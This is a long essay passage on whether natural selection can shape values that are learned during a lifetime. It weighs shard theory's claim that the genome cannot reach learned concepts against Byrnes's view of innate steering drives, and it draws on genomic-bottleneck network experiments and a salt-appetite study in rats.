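# Can natural selection shape values that are learned from scratch?

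## The objection and its terms

Natural selection makes some gene variants more common and others rarer, depending on their effects. Few biologists doubt that it accounts for eyes and livers, or for hunger and thirst. Yet humans, like many other animals, acquire most of what they want during their own lives. A woman may be devoted to a friend she met at nineteen, for example, but there is no gene for that friend. The woman got her genes at conception, long before they met, and her devotion grew out of years of shared meals and late phone calls. Can natural selection have shaped such a value?

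Some writers argue that natural selection could not have shaped values that are learned from scratch, or could have done so only crudely. Much of the recent debate took place among researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend and wondered whether human evolution was a useful precedent. But the underlying question is about animals, and stating it properly requires some terms from evolutionary biology and the theory of learning.

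### Selection and fitness

Suppose wolves hunt a herd of deer, and some of the deer carry a gene variant that makes them a little faster. Those deer escape more often and leave more fawns, many of which inherit the variant, so a growing share of the herd carries it over the generations. Each deer dies, but copies of the variant persist. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, the genes are "replicators" and the deer are their "vehicles". Gene-level selection is the change in a variant's frequency caused by its effects on its own transmission, whatever route those effects take.

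The fitness of a trait or variant is the number of descendants, or gene copies, that its bearers can expect to leave relative to others. Because this is an expected number, lightning may kill the fastest deer in the herd without making speed any less fit.

Counting only an animal's own offspring leaves out too much, because relatives carry copies of the same variants. *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, a Cambridge introduction to the subject, raises the puzzle of insects that taste foul to predators. The taste can deter a bird only once the bird has eaten the insect, so the insect itself gains nothing. Its siblings may gain a good deal if the bird leaves them alone afterwards. Biologists handle such cases with inclusive fitness, which adds to an individual's own reproductive output the output of its kin, weighted by how closely they are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's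 *Notes to Sociobiology* gives the simplified form of William Hamilton's 1964 rule, under which a costly act that helps a relative can evolve when

$$rb > c$$

where $b$ is the benefit to the relative, $c$ the cost to the one who acts, and $r$ their relatedness. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's joke that he would gladly die for two brothers or eight first cousins. Full siblings share on average half their genes by descent and first cousins an eighth, so either bargain yields a benefit of 1 against a cost of 1, and Haldane exactly breaks even. A third brother would satisfy Hamilton's inequality.

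The foul-tasting insect example also involves learning, in this case by another species. The insect's genes help their copies survive only if birds learn that such insects taste bad.

### Reward, prediction and value

Reinforcement learning makes actions or plans more likely when reward follows them. Computer scientists have an exact version, which Abrantes and colleagues set out. At each moment $t$ the learner observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward $r_t$, which is a single number. It then adjusts its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, so as to increase the expected return

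$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $\gamma$, usually a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Brains are messier than this. Still, the formula makes one thing plain, which is that the learner's target consists of rewards and nothing else. Offspring do not appear in it.

In AI research, an engineer writes the reward function, the rule that turns a situation into a reward signal. In animals, it ultimately comes from evolution across generations, as Hamidi and Deacon (2026) observe in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They prefer theories that derive reward from the body's efforts to keep its temperature, salt and so on within livable bounds, but note that these theories also rely on evolution to explain where the bounds come from.

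Innate drives are the components of the reward function that the genome builds, such as reward for sweetness or relief from thirst. A learned value is something, such as a person, a place or an ideal, that an individual has come to want or care about through experience. For example, a small child's liking for sugar is an innate drive, while the same child's attachment to the corner bakery ten years later is a learned value, even though the liking for sugar contributed a lot to it.

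Brains also learn without reward. In self-supervised learning, a learner predicts parts of its sensory input from other parts and adjusts when it is wrong. The woman hears steps on the stairs and expects a certain face at the door, and her brain adjusts when a different one appears. She may have formed her concept of her friend this way. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Quintin Pope (2022) quotes Alex Turner, a fellow alignment researcher, who argues that learners acquire concepts such as lollipops and people early, while learning to predict, and so easily form values around them.

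### Learning from scratch

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, says that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. By this he means that a system starts out useless to the organism, sending out signals that improve fitness no more often than chance, and becomes useful only through learning within the individual's lifetime. A neural network with random starting weights and a blank flash drive both fit the definition. Byrnes includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum in this class and excludes the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are active and useful from birth.

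Learning from scratch does not make the brain a blank slate. The learning rule, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which each region learns can all be innate. Byrnes says that even 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would count as learning from scratch. When the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022), in *The heritability of human values*, accused Pope and Turner of something close to blank-slate thinking, Byrnes replied with the example of an image-recognition network whose designers wire nearby pixels together in a way they don't wire distant ones. The network has plenty of built-in structure, but with random weights it recognises nothing until someone trains it.

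Learning from scratch also does not mean nurture over nature. Some parts of the brain do not learn from scratch. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run. Behavior that is learned from scratch can also be innate in the ordinary sense. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but does not encode how to sing one. The bird learns how by trial and error, and every normal member of the species ends up singing much the same song.

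Plasticity is much broader than learning from scratch. It includes any lasting change in the brain under specific conditions. For example, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it has won. This is plasticity, but the circuit is more like a counter than a system that could learn thousands of different things.

Researchers disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes counts Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, as a supporter of the hypothesis, and expects most evolutionary psychologists to disagree with it. Evidence from newborns should settle the question but so far has not, partly because even a three-month-old baby has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. The objection to selection requires only the much weaker claim that people learn most of what they value, which is hard to deny for friends,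 home towns and football clubs.

### Two nested processes

Selection acts across generations, while learning happens much faster, within each lifetime. Abrantes and colleagues call evolution the outer loop and learning the inner loop. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes how the two interact in an ordinary animal species. The members of a generation learn throughout their lives, and their brains together undergo many billions of small changes. When they die, everything they learned is lost. Because some left more offspring than others, the next generation has a slightly different mix of gene variants, and it starts learning from scratch.

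Pope estimates that one human brain goes through about 1.2 billion learning updates in the time selection takes to make a single adjustment to the gene pool, assuming a conservative two updates per second over a twenty-year generation. If a young animal is learning to want the wrong things, nothing in the evolutionary process corrects it during its life; at most, the animal leaves fewer offspring. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) point out in *The Past Explains the Present* that the selection that produced an organism's genes happened before the organism lived, so it could not respond to the conditions the organism would meet.

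Humans are a more complicated case because they pass on part of what they learn through culture. The woman's daughter may grow fond of the friend too, from stories and visits. Through her mother's egg cell, she may inherit gene variants that affect, for instance, how rewarding she finds company, but she does not inherit the fondness itself.

### The objection

With these terms in place the argument against selection is short.

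1. An adult's values come mostly from learning during that adult's own life.
2. This learning responds to reward and to prediction error, and neither of them measures fitness.
3. Nobody inherits, through the genes, what a parent has learned.
4. So natural selection does not shape learned values.

Pope's 2022 essay comes close to the first three steps. Pope argues that evolution "optimized over our learning process and reward circuitry" and did not directly optimize over values. Pope adds that a person's learning process, reward circuitry and environment together "screen off" the influence of evolution on that person's values. In statistics, this means that anyone who knew all three would predict the person's values no better for also knowing the evolutionary history. Similarly, someone who has the recipe, the ingredients and the oven can predict the cake without knowing who wrote the recipe,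 even though the writer greatly influenced the cake. Pope accepts that evolution influences values through the learning process and reward circuitry. The fourth step goes further than Pope does.

The conclusion also goes further than the premises allow. Calluses form during life in response to friction, not fitness, and children don't inherit them from their parents. By the same reasoning, selection could not have helped shape how skin thickens. That is very hard to believe, because the capacity to thicken under friction is heritable and useful. To reach the fourth step, the objection needs an extra assumption that selection can shape a trait only if offspring inherit it ready-made or the process that builds it tracks fitness. A defender can fairly reply that skin has one simple response to one reliable signal, whereas a human learner can come to value almost anything. But that reply no longer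 shows that selection cannot shape learned values, and instead raises the question of how much control selection has over them.

### Three conclusions

Part of the trouble is that people take three different conclusions from these premises, and often slide from one to another without noticing.

The most modest claim is that organisms do not have fitness as a goal. Tooby and Cosmides traced the contrary belief to a confusion of levels. Selection looks a little like goal-seeking, and some psychological mechanisms do seek goals, so people easily attribute to the animal the "goal" of the process that produced it. They wrote, in a line quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". The wiki illustrates this with taste. If taste buds aimed at fitness, people who ate too many calories and too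 few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

Pope also supports this conclusion by arguing that selection cannot act on a trait that does not vary. No ancestral human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so none could value it, and the tendency to value it did not vary. This seems right, but it applies only to that one abstract concept. Ancestral humans did have friends, children and rivals, and presumably differed in how much they cared about them, so the argument gives no reason to think that selection left those values alone.

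A bolder conclusion is that genes cannot specify particular values. Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that the genome cannot hardwire a circuit to detect, say, thoughts about one's family, because that concept does not form in a predictable place in the brain. Even if Turner is right, the boldest conclusion, that selection has no influence on values at all, does not follow. Turner grants that the genome indirectly helps to specify the whole adult brain and all its concepts. Suppose a gene variant makes company slightly more rewarding, its carriers form closer friendships as a result, and close friends help them to raise more children. The variant would spread, and people would come to value their friends more, even though no gene specified any particular friend.

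The dispute is about how precisely genes can specify values and how far selection influences the values that learning produces. Hardly anyone involved thinks that organisms have fitness as a goal. Turner and Pope think the genome has no direct access to learned values. Byrnes thinks selection exerts its influence through innate drives, and a third group thinks learning is just how some adaptations develop.

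## The view that the genome cannot reach learned values directly

*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of online essays that began in July 2022, tries to explain how people acquire their values. In one essay, Turner argues that genes cannot hardwire a response to a learned concept. This is the best case anyone has made for the claim that genes cannot specify particular values, and it is easier to follow after a brief account of what Pope and Turner mean by a value.

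### Values as shards

In shard theory, a "shard" is an influence on decisions that reward has built up and that particular contexts activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, explains the theory with a case much like the following. A young man tells a joke and his friend smiles. The smile triggers a reward signal in the young man's brain, which reinforces the thoughts that came just before, such as deciding to meet up or thinking of the joke. Similar thoughts then become more likely in similar situations. After a few hundred such evenings, he is lastingly inclined to seek out his friend.

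How strongly a shard influences behavior depends on the situation. A liking for sweets may affect someone much more in the sweets aisle than at a desk, which is why the same person might plan a route through the supermarket that avoids the aisle. In expected utility theory, by contrast, an agent ranks all outcomes on a single scale and uses it in every situation. Pope, interviewed in 2023 on the podcast AXRP, also separated values from reward, calling reward "the chisel that shapes those values". The reward signal leads the young man to care about his friend, not about the reward itself.

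*Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (ErisApprentice, 2024) found that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences on learning. The theory's first step matters most for the question of selection. A smile can start a friendship because genes can build a circuit that responds to smiles, but Turner argues that they cannot build one that responds to the thought of death.

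### A concept without an address

An adult's concept of death comes from funerals, hospital visits, a dead bird in the garden and perhaps some biology lessons. For genes to make people fear death directly, they would have to build a circuit that fires only when a person thinks about death, and that triggers fear. That circuit would have to connect to the neurons that carry the concept. But the genes contain the wiring instructions from conception, years before the concept exists, and in Turner's view the cortex probably starts out with random connections, so where the concept forms depends on learning. Turner notes that even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. The neurons that carry one particular idea will vary far more, so genes cannot specify a connection to them.

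Turner came to this view through a problem in AI. A programmer who wants an AI system to value trees cannot write code that reads the system's concept of a tree before training starts, because nobody knows which part of the trained network will hold it. Turner reasons that the genome has the same difficulty locating concepts that the brain has yet to learn.

Turner treats the learning-from-scratch hypothesis as sufficient for the argument but not necessary, because the genome might be unable to access learned values directly even if the hypothesis is false. A cortex with a good deal of built-in structure might still store the concept of "death" in different neurons in each person. The distinction matters because researchers have not settled whether the cortex learns from scratch.

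According to Turner, innate circuits cannot detect many kinds of thought, including thoughts about one's family, seeking power or cheating on a partner, and the judgement that someone else has higher status. They also cannot detect the suspicion of a scam, so genes cannot directly connect that suspicion to a wish to punish. Turner applies the same view to some well-known biases, arguing, for instance, that no innate circuit recognises a sunk cost and makes people keep spending because of it. Turner also holds that no innate routine ensures that a child still loves the dog after learning that animals consist of cells.

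Genes can reach signals that arrive at fixed places. For example, genes fix the position of the cells that carry signals out of the retina, so an innate circuit could take input from those cells, detect cute faces and trigger reward. Pope's other examples include pulling a hand back from something hot and infants' tendency to look at anything face-like.

Pope also suggests that anger and awe may be accessible to the genome, because each may have a characteristic pattern of electrical activity across the whole brain, and researchers can classify emotions from scalp recordings with better than chance accuracy. If so, genes could affect how rewarding a person finds awe, and through that how religious the person becomes. This is a large concession, because awe is not a sensory signal and is close to some of the things people value most.

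Geoffrey Miller replies in *The heritability of human values* that genes need not scan a brain to influence its values. Other critics have proposed innate signals that could tag a concept while it forms. Neither reply relies on a hardwired connection to the concept of death.

### Turner's trilemma

Turner puts the conclusion as a choice between three possibilities, at least one of which must be true:

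1. The problem of inaccessible concepts is solvable for AI, and the genome has solved it.
2. The genome has solved it in some way that AI researchers cannot copy.
3. The genome cannot directly address the vast majority of interesting mental events, concepts and properties.

Turner chooses the third option, that genes have no direct access to learned concepts. The first two differ only in whether engineers could borrow the solution, so for biology they are the same. The remaining question is whether genes have direct access, and the answer could easily vary from one concept to another.

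The third option applies only to the "vast majority" of concepts. People have tens of thousands of concepts, and most of them, such as Tuesday or double-entry bookkeeping, never mattered to ancestral reproduction. The third option could therefore be true even if genes could reach a handful of concepts, such as kin, mates, rivals and bodily danger. Genes would then have a great deal of control over the values that matter most to fitness. Turner also believes that genes cannot reach concepts such as family, but that is a further claim that needs its own support.

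### People born blind

Some of that support comes from blindness. A critic might suggest that concepts have predictable positions relative to one another, even if they have no fixed position in the skull. Neurons that detect edges form in the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain. Perhaps neurons for shapes always form a certain distance beyond them, and neurons for the concept of a person a certain distance beyond those. Genes could then build a circuit that checks the spot where the concept of a person forms.

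Turner answers that people who are blind from birth develop a very different layout, so their concept of a person should lie somewhere else. A circuit that checked the usual spot would miss it, and blind people would lack whatever concern for others the circuit normally produces. Yet blind people do care about others, so the circuit either contributes little to that concern or doesn't exist. Turner thinks it doesn't exist. Pope argues in the interview that most blind people in ancestral environments probably died, so selection is unlikely to have adapted human learning to blindness, and still the blind and the sighted have much the same values. Pope adds that people who have had only one brain hemisphere since soon after birth behave much like everyone else.

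The anatomical premise looks weaker than Turner supposed. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* cites brain scans by Bedny and colleagues, who found that congenitally blind and sighted adults use the same regions to think about other people's thoughts and feelings, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the junction between the temporal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* draws on the same scans and suggests that blind people may rely more on language to reach the same result.

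These scans undercut the claim that thoughts about people must be somewhere radically different in a blind person's brain. But the smallest volume they can distinguish holds hundreds of thousands of neurons, so they don't show that any particular concept occupies the same neurons in two people.

Blindness appears to make some difference to social development. *Social cognition in the blind brain* cites several laboratory studies in which blind children had trouble representing what others think and feel. In *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave children aged seven to ten false-belief tasks, in which a child has to work out what someone with a mistaken belief will think or do. The 23 totally blind children scored significantly lower than the 60 sighted ones, and 33 legally blind children scored in between, though the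 size of the gap depended on verbal ability. Other researchers have found delays only in children whose blindness has a neural cause.

These tests measure understanding, and a child can be devoted to a friend and still misjudge what that friend believes. The tests therefore neither confirm nor refute Pope's claim about values, which seems right judging by everyday acquaintance. The blindness argument counts against a circuit that depends on a concept's exact position, but Turner acknowledges that genes might locate a concept in other ways.

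### Three estimates

Turner allows that selection, given enough time, might produce some other circuit that checks whether a person is thinking about people. He first put the probability below 4 percent. After a conversation with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, he raised it to about 8 percent for the claim that several interesting mental events are accessible to the genome, though he still found it highly implausible that most are. He lowered it to 3 percent on August 29, 2022.

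He cited a dispute from the 1950s as at least part of his reason for the last change. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behavior, had attributed the pecking of newly hatched chicks to innate forces. Daniel Lehrman objected that pecking develops from movements the chick already makes inside the egg, as Zing-Yang Kuo's embryo studies had shown. Lehrman argued that calling the behavior innate adds nothing to our understanding of how it develops.

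This doesn't seem to justify lowering the estimate by more than half. Kuo's work shows that pecking has a developmental history, but chick embryos go through much the same history in every generation, partly because of their genes. Besides, pecking is a movement, and Turner's question is about concepts. The estimates are useful mainly as a sign of his confidence, because "several interesting mental events" is vague enough that two people could agree completely about the brain and still give different odds.

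### The size of the genome

A separate argument for the same view starts from quantity. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and can carry at most two bits, so the whole sequence holds about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. About 20,000 of its genes code for proteins. The cortex, meanwhile, has on the order of ten billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses. To record which of the ten billion neurons a single synapse leads to takes

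$$\log_2 10^{10} \approx 33 \text{ bits}$$

and there are a hundred trillion synapses to record. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that a full list of cortical connections would need at least $10^{15}$ bits, which is five or six orders of magnitude more than the genome can hold. Diamond, in *DNA to AI*, an article from the same laboratory, gives the ratio as 400,000 to one.

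The human genome is far too small to specify every connection in the brain, but the genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify the worm's entire wiring diagram. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection has $302^2$ entries, or about 90,000. Its genome can carry some 200 million bits, so the table would take up less than a hundredth of its capacity.

This proves that genes don't list the connections of a human cortex, but not that they can't specify a particular value. Specifying a value doesn't require specifying a whole cortex, and a short rule can produce a large structure. For example, Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors" generates a grid of any size. Much of the human genome also appears to have no function, which suggests that its length is not the main limit on what it can specify.

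The neuroscientist Zador, who named this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck", drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behavior is innate and that the genome contains it in compressed form. A colt walks within hours of birth, too soon to have learned much. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and a pup raised by foster parents of the other species still digs like its biological parents.

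Zador also explains why selection should favor such abilities. Suppose one species performs at 98 percent of its adult level from birth, while a competitor starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up. If their adult levels are equal, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the month and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage when it eventually leads to a higher level, as it may when surroundings change within a lifetime. For example, a fruit-eating animal could evolve an innate tendency to look for trees, but each animal has to learn where the local groves are. This example is also compatible with shard theory.

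### Squeezing a network through a small code

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested how much ability a small code can carry, using two artificial neural networks. The p-network (for phenotype) performs a task such as recognising handwritten digits. The g-network (for genome) is much smaller and is never given the digits. Each neuron in the p-network has a label, a short string of ones and zeros that stands in for the molecular tags on real neurons. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair generates the whole p-network.

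The researchers wanted a code that was both good and short. They express this as minimising

$$J = E_0(G) + \lambda H(G)$$

where $G$ is the g-network, $E_0(G)$ is the error that the p-network makes before any training of its own, $H(G)$ is the complexity of the code, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. In practice they fixed the size of the g-network and reduced the error. They trained a p-network briefly on its task, trained the g-network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths, used the g-network to generate a fresh p-network, and started again. For the image tasks they went through this cycle 500 times.

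| Task | Connections and other parameters in the full network | Compression | Performance before training | Performance of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Color photographs in ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3.3 million | 492-fold | close to fully trained | – |
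| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | close to fully trained | – |

Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy on either image task. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths that the g-network had produced for the digit task, accuracy before training fell to 10 percent, so the ability depended on the specific pattern of connections.

These results badly weaken any argument that innate abilities must be crude because the genome is small. The code for the better digit network has 1,973 parameters. At 32 bits each, that is about 63,000 bits, or roughly a hundred-thousandth of what the human genome could hold. The comparison is loose because real genes don't work like a g-network, but the genome clearly has room for recognisers more sophisticated than a sweetness detector.

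Shuvaev and colleagues don't show that evolution has built such recognizers into the human cortex. Each cycle copied what the p-network had learned back into the code, which natural selection cannot do, since animals don't write what they learn into their genes. They concede that this is biologically unrealistic, though they think selection could reach a similar result more slowly, by favoring animals that learn a useful behavior ever faster until they hardly need to learn it. They also note that their simple model of the advantage of early competence does not explain why young mammals are helpless for so long. The highest compression they report, a few thousandfold on video games, is far below 400,000-fold.

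Some of the other findings fit shard theory quite well, because compression preserved general information best. The researchers took only the first layer of the photograph network, which responds to simple visual features, and used it to start a network that reads house numbers. The compressed version reached 50 percent accuracy in about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for an uncompressed copy. The last two layers, which are more specific to the original categories, made learning slower than a random start. The simulated cheetah gave a similar result. Without compression, it often learned to tumble along on its head or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running. With compression, it ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

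None of this answers Turner's main argument, because the g-network doesn't have to locate any concepts. It uses labels that the researchers assigned in advance. In the digit network, the code always assigns "seven" to the same neuron, so an innate circuit could easily attach a reward to it. Turner's argument is about concepts that a brain forms for itself in no predetermined place, and the experiments include none of these.

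The digit and photograph networks do widen the range of things that genes might reach. Turner's example of something within reach is a detector for cute faces, and the networks suggest that innate detectors could be considerably more elaborate, provided they work from the senses. A concept such as death or a swindle, which has no characteristic look or sound, remains out of reach. A follow-up, *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), gives further reason to doubt that the genome can specify the exact address of a cell. In its model, the genome encodes only probabilities for the strength of connections between types of cell, and each brain is a random sample from them. A connection could then reliably reach a type of cell, but not a particular cell.

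### Direct and indirect control

Turner's argument supports the conclusion that genes cannot specify most particular values directly, but not the stronger claim that selection has no influence on them. "I'm not arguing for a blank slatist interpretation of human learning," Pope says in the interview. For any behavioral trait, Pope's starting guess is that genes and environment contribute about half each.

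Pope accepts that genes influence values but disputes how they do it. Genes build a reward system and affect how strongly it responds to sugar. They don't build a circuit that makes someone want ice cream on seeing it, but the reward system produces that desire in a town with ice cream. Genes also influence how the parts of the brain connect, how fast each part learns, how noisy its neurons are and where an infant tends to look. Any of these can change what a person comes to value.

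Fear of death can arise in the same indirect way. People have innate reactions to pain and perhaps to heights and sudden loud noises. They also come to want many things that they cannot have if they are dead, so anyone who understands what death is can infer that it is worth avoiding. Young children, who don't yet understand death, often need an adult to explain that the dead are not just asleep.

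A gene variant that slightly strengthens the dislike of pain could spread by making its carriers more careful with their lives, just as one that makes company more rewarding could spread through friendship. This indirect route is less precise, though, because a stronger dislike of pain also changes how people feel about dentists, childbirth and long-distance running. Some of those changes may reduce the number of offspring by more than the extra caution increases it. If geneticists found a variant that altered only a person's attitude to death, or only their attitude to power, it would show fine control over a single concept, however indirect the route. Turner's argument does not rule out such a variant, but it gives a good reason to expect very few of them.

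## The view that selection acts through innate drives

A stronger dislike of pain changes how people feel about dentists as well as death, so if genes had only a handful of such drives to adjust, selection could shape learned values only roughly. Steven Byrnes thinks there are a great many. Byrnes agrees with Turner that genes cannot wire a reward directly to a learned concept, but thinks the small part of the brain that does not learn from scratch contains an elaborate set of circuits, different in every species, that train the rest of the brain to want things that helped ancestors reproduce. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone defends much the same view in the magazine Asterisk.

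### Steering and learning

*Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem, which is everything else, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Some steering circuits control the body directly, while others send rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem.

Byrnes compares the steering circuits to business logic, the programmers' term for code that handles particular real-world requirements, such as a line in tax software that attaches an extra form for customers in Texas. In an undernourished animal, for example, innate circuits produce the feeling of hunger, make food more rewarding, slow growth, lower fertility and dull pain. An animal could hardly learn by trial and error to lower its fertility in a famine, because the results would come much too late.

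Squirrels and people have cortexes that learn in broadly similar ways, yet squirrels bury nuts and people worry about their standing at work. Byrnes attributes most of the difference to reward. In this admittedly oversimplified picture, a squirrel's brainstem sends a reward when the animal buries nuts in the fall, and a human's sends one when the person gains social status. Similarly, the same learning program can become good at chess or Go, depending on which game it plays and is rewarded for winning. Marblestone suggests that beavers may get a reward for picking up sticks. The squirrel, human and beaver rewards are illustrations, and no one has traced the circuits that would produce them.

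Rewards can't account for the whole difference between squirrels and humans, since a squirrel with human rewards would still have paws and a tiny cortex. Byrnes notes that the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87 percent of a human brain, 51 percent of a chicken's and 22 percent of a frog's, and infers that flexible intelligence requires a large Learning Subsystem. On this view, rewards affect what an animal wants, and the size of its Learning Subsystem affects how cleverly it can pursue those things.

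The steering circuits reward food, warmth, play and exploration rather than reproduction itself. Marblestone points out that a reward for reproduction would come far too late, because an animal that needed it to learn would already have died or failed to mate. The other rewards come early enough to be useful.

An innate drive is also different from a goal. Someone may badly want to get out of debt, but no innate circuit represents debt. The goal comes from a learned understanding of what debt is, combined with drives that make some of its consequences unpleasant. Byrnes holds that all motivation comes ultimately from the Steering Subsystem, with "no exceptions". Suppose a stranger tells you that you ought to put pebbles in your ears, because your ears have no pebbles in them and should. You can keep asking why, but no answer will move you unless it eventually connects with something you already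 find motivating in itself. Byrnes thinks such chains of reasons end in innate drives.

Byrnes also cites high-functioning sociopaths, who can correctly answer questions about honor and justice without feeling any pull to act on the answers. Byrnes has known a couple of them well and concludes that intelligence doesn't produce a wish to behave ethically without certain social drives. Two acquaintances are weak evidence, and sociopaths may differ from other people in how they learn as well as in their drives. But if Byrnes is right that nearly everyone has the same drives at very different strengths, selection has variation to act on.

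### A second pair of eyes

An innate circuit can reward only what it can detect. The brainstem circuit that makes mice run from an approaching bird detects a dark blob expanding in the upper part of the field of view. A mouse can't safely learn this response by trial and error, since one error may be fatal.

In Byrnes's view, the visual cortex can't house the detector because it has to learn its visual patterns from experience, so Turner's argument about inaccessible concepts applies even to an expanding blob. The genome therefore needs a separate visual system whose layout it can specify, and mammals have one in the superior colliculus, part of the midbrain. Taste similarly has one processing area in the cortex and another in the brainstem. Even in fruit flies, smell signals go both to the mushroom body, a learning center, and to the lateral horn, which handles innate responses.

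David Linden's *Accidental Mind* treats this duplication as a sign of clumsy design. Byrnes replies that an engineer would want both systems. The innate one can respond to a few important things from birth, and the learned one can learn patterns too specific for evolution to have anticipated, such as the smell of one tree.

An innate detector that makes a mouse run by reflex could also send a training signal, so that the mouse comes to dislike the open field where it saw the blob. Byrnes thinks that humans have innate detectors for heights, snakes, screams, nutritious food, and promising mates and places to live. Each would let selection influence many learned values. For instance, a person might come to love a particular valley partly because an innate circuit responds to some feature of its landscape.

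### Birdsong

To explain learning from scratch, Byrnes imagined a bird with an innate ability to recognize good song but no innate ability to sing. Real songbirds partly resemble it. A young songbird memorizes an older tutor's song, then practices thousands of times and gradually comes closer to what it remembers. According to Marblestone, certain dopamine neurons signal whether a note came out closer to the tutor's version or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so it performs the song without correcting it.

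A chick learns its song from a tutor rather than inheriting it, and with a different tutor it would learn a different song, within the limits of its species. But the urge to copy, the reward for accuracy, and the switch between practice and performance are innate. Selection could easily have favored all three because they help birds attract mates. The song's content is therefore learned, while its function is innate.

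The case also bears on how genes can influence a value with learned content. The bird learns its standard of a good song and works hard to meet it. An innate reward therefore seems to depend on a learned memory, a kind of connection that should be difficult to form if Turner's argument is right. This may work because songbirds have brain regions dedicated to song, which may make the memory much easier to locate than a human concept of friendship. However, Byrnes says in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* that researchers may not know how the bird's brain judges its success. The brain might compare the sound with an innate template, a memory of adult birds or something else.

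### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

The best experimental case for innate control over learned wants comes from *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013). The researchers trained 12 rats that had never been salt-deficient. From time to time, a metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a tube squirted a 9 percent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, preceded a squirt of sugar solution, and a third preceded nothing.

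The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall when it appeared. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without either solution, so the rats could not discover that the salt would now taste good.

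The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Over 80 percent of them also began to make the tongue and paw movements that rats make when they taste something pleasant. Their interest in the sugar lever did not increase, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Later that day the rats did taste the solution again, and mostly seemed to like it. Five days after the test, when their salt levels were back to normal, the salt lever partly repelled them again, even though the solution had tasted pleasant the last time they had it.

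A learner that simply remembered how good or bad each thing had been would have kept away from the lever. Robinson and Berridge describe what happened instead with a formula for the value of a cue at the moment an animal meets it:

$$\tilde V(s_t) = r_t + \log \kappa + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the cue, $r_t$ is the value the animal has learned for it, $\kappa$ is the current state of the body and brain, and the last term is the value the animal expects afterwards, discounted by $\gamma$. In the state in which the rat learned about the lever, $\kappa$ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. Suppose that value is −3. If salt deficiency raises $\log \kappa$ to 5 and the last term is zero, the lever's value rises to +2 without any new learning.

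The formula doesn't show that $\kappa$ must apply specifically to salt. If $\kappa$ raised the value of everything, the rats would also have become keener on the other levers. The rats must therefore have learned that the lever predicted salt, as well as how unpleasant the salt had been. Robinson and Berridge accordingly attribute the change to a sensory memory of saltiness, which the rat's new bodily state made attractive.

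This shows fairly directly how selection can influence a learned want. No ancestral rat met a metal lever that came out of a wall, so there can be no gene for wanting one. The rats inherited a rule that salt is good when the body lacks it, and the rule immediately applied to whatever each rat had learned to associate with salt. Robinson and Berridge mention reports of wild elephants in Kenya that had chewed salty rocks in a volcanic cave and later followed the smell of smoke from an eruption back to the mountain.

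### When thirsty rats failed to work it out

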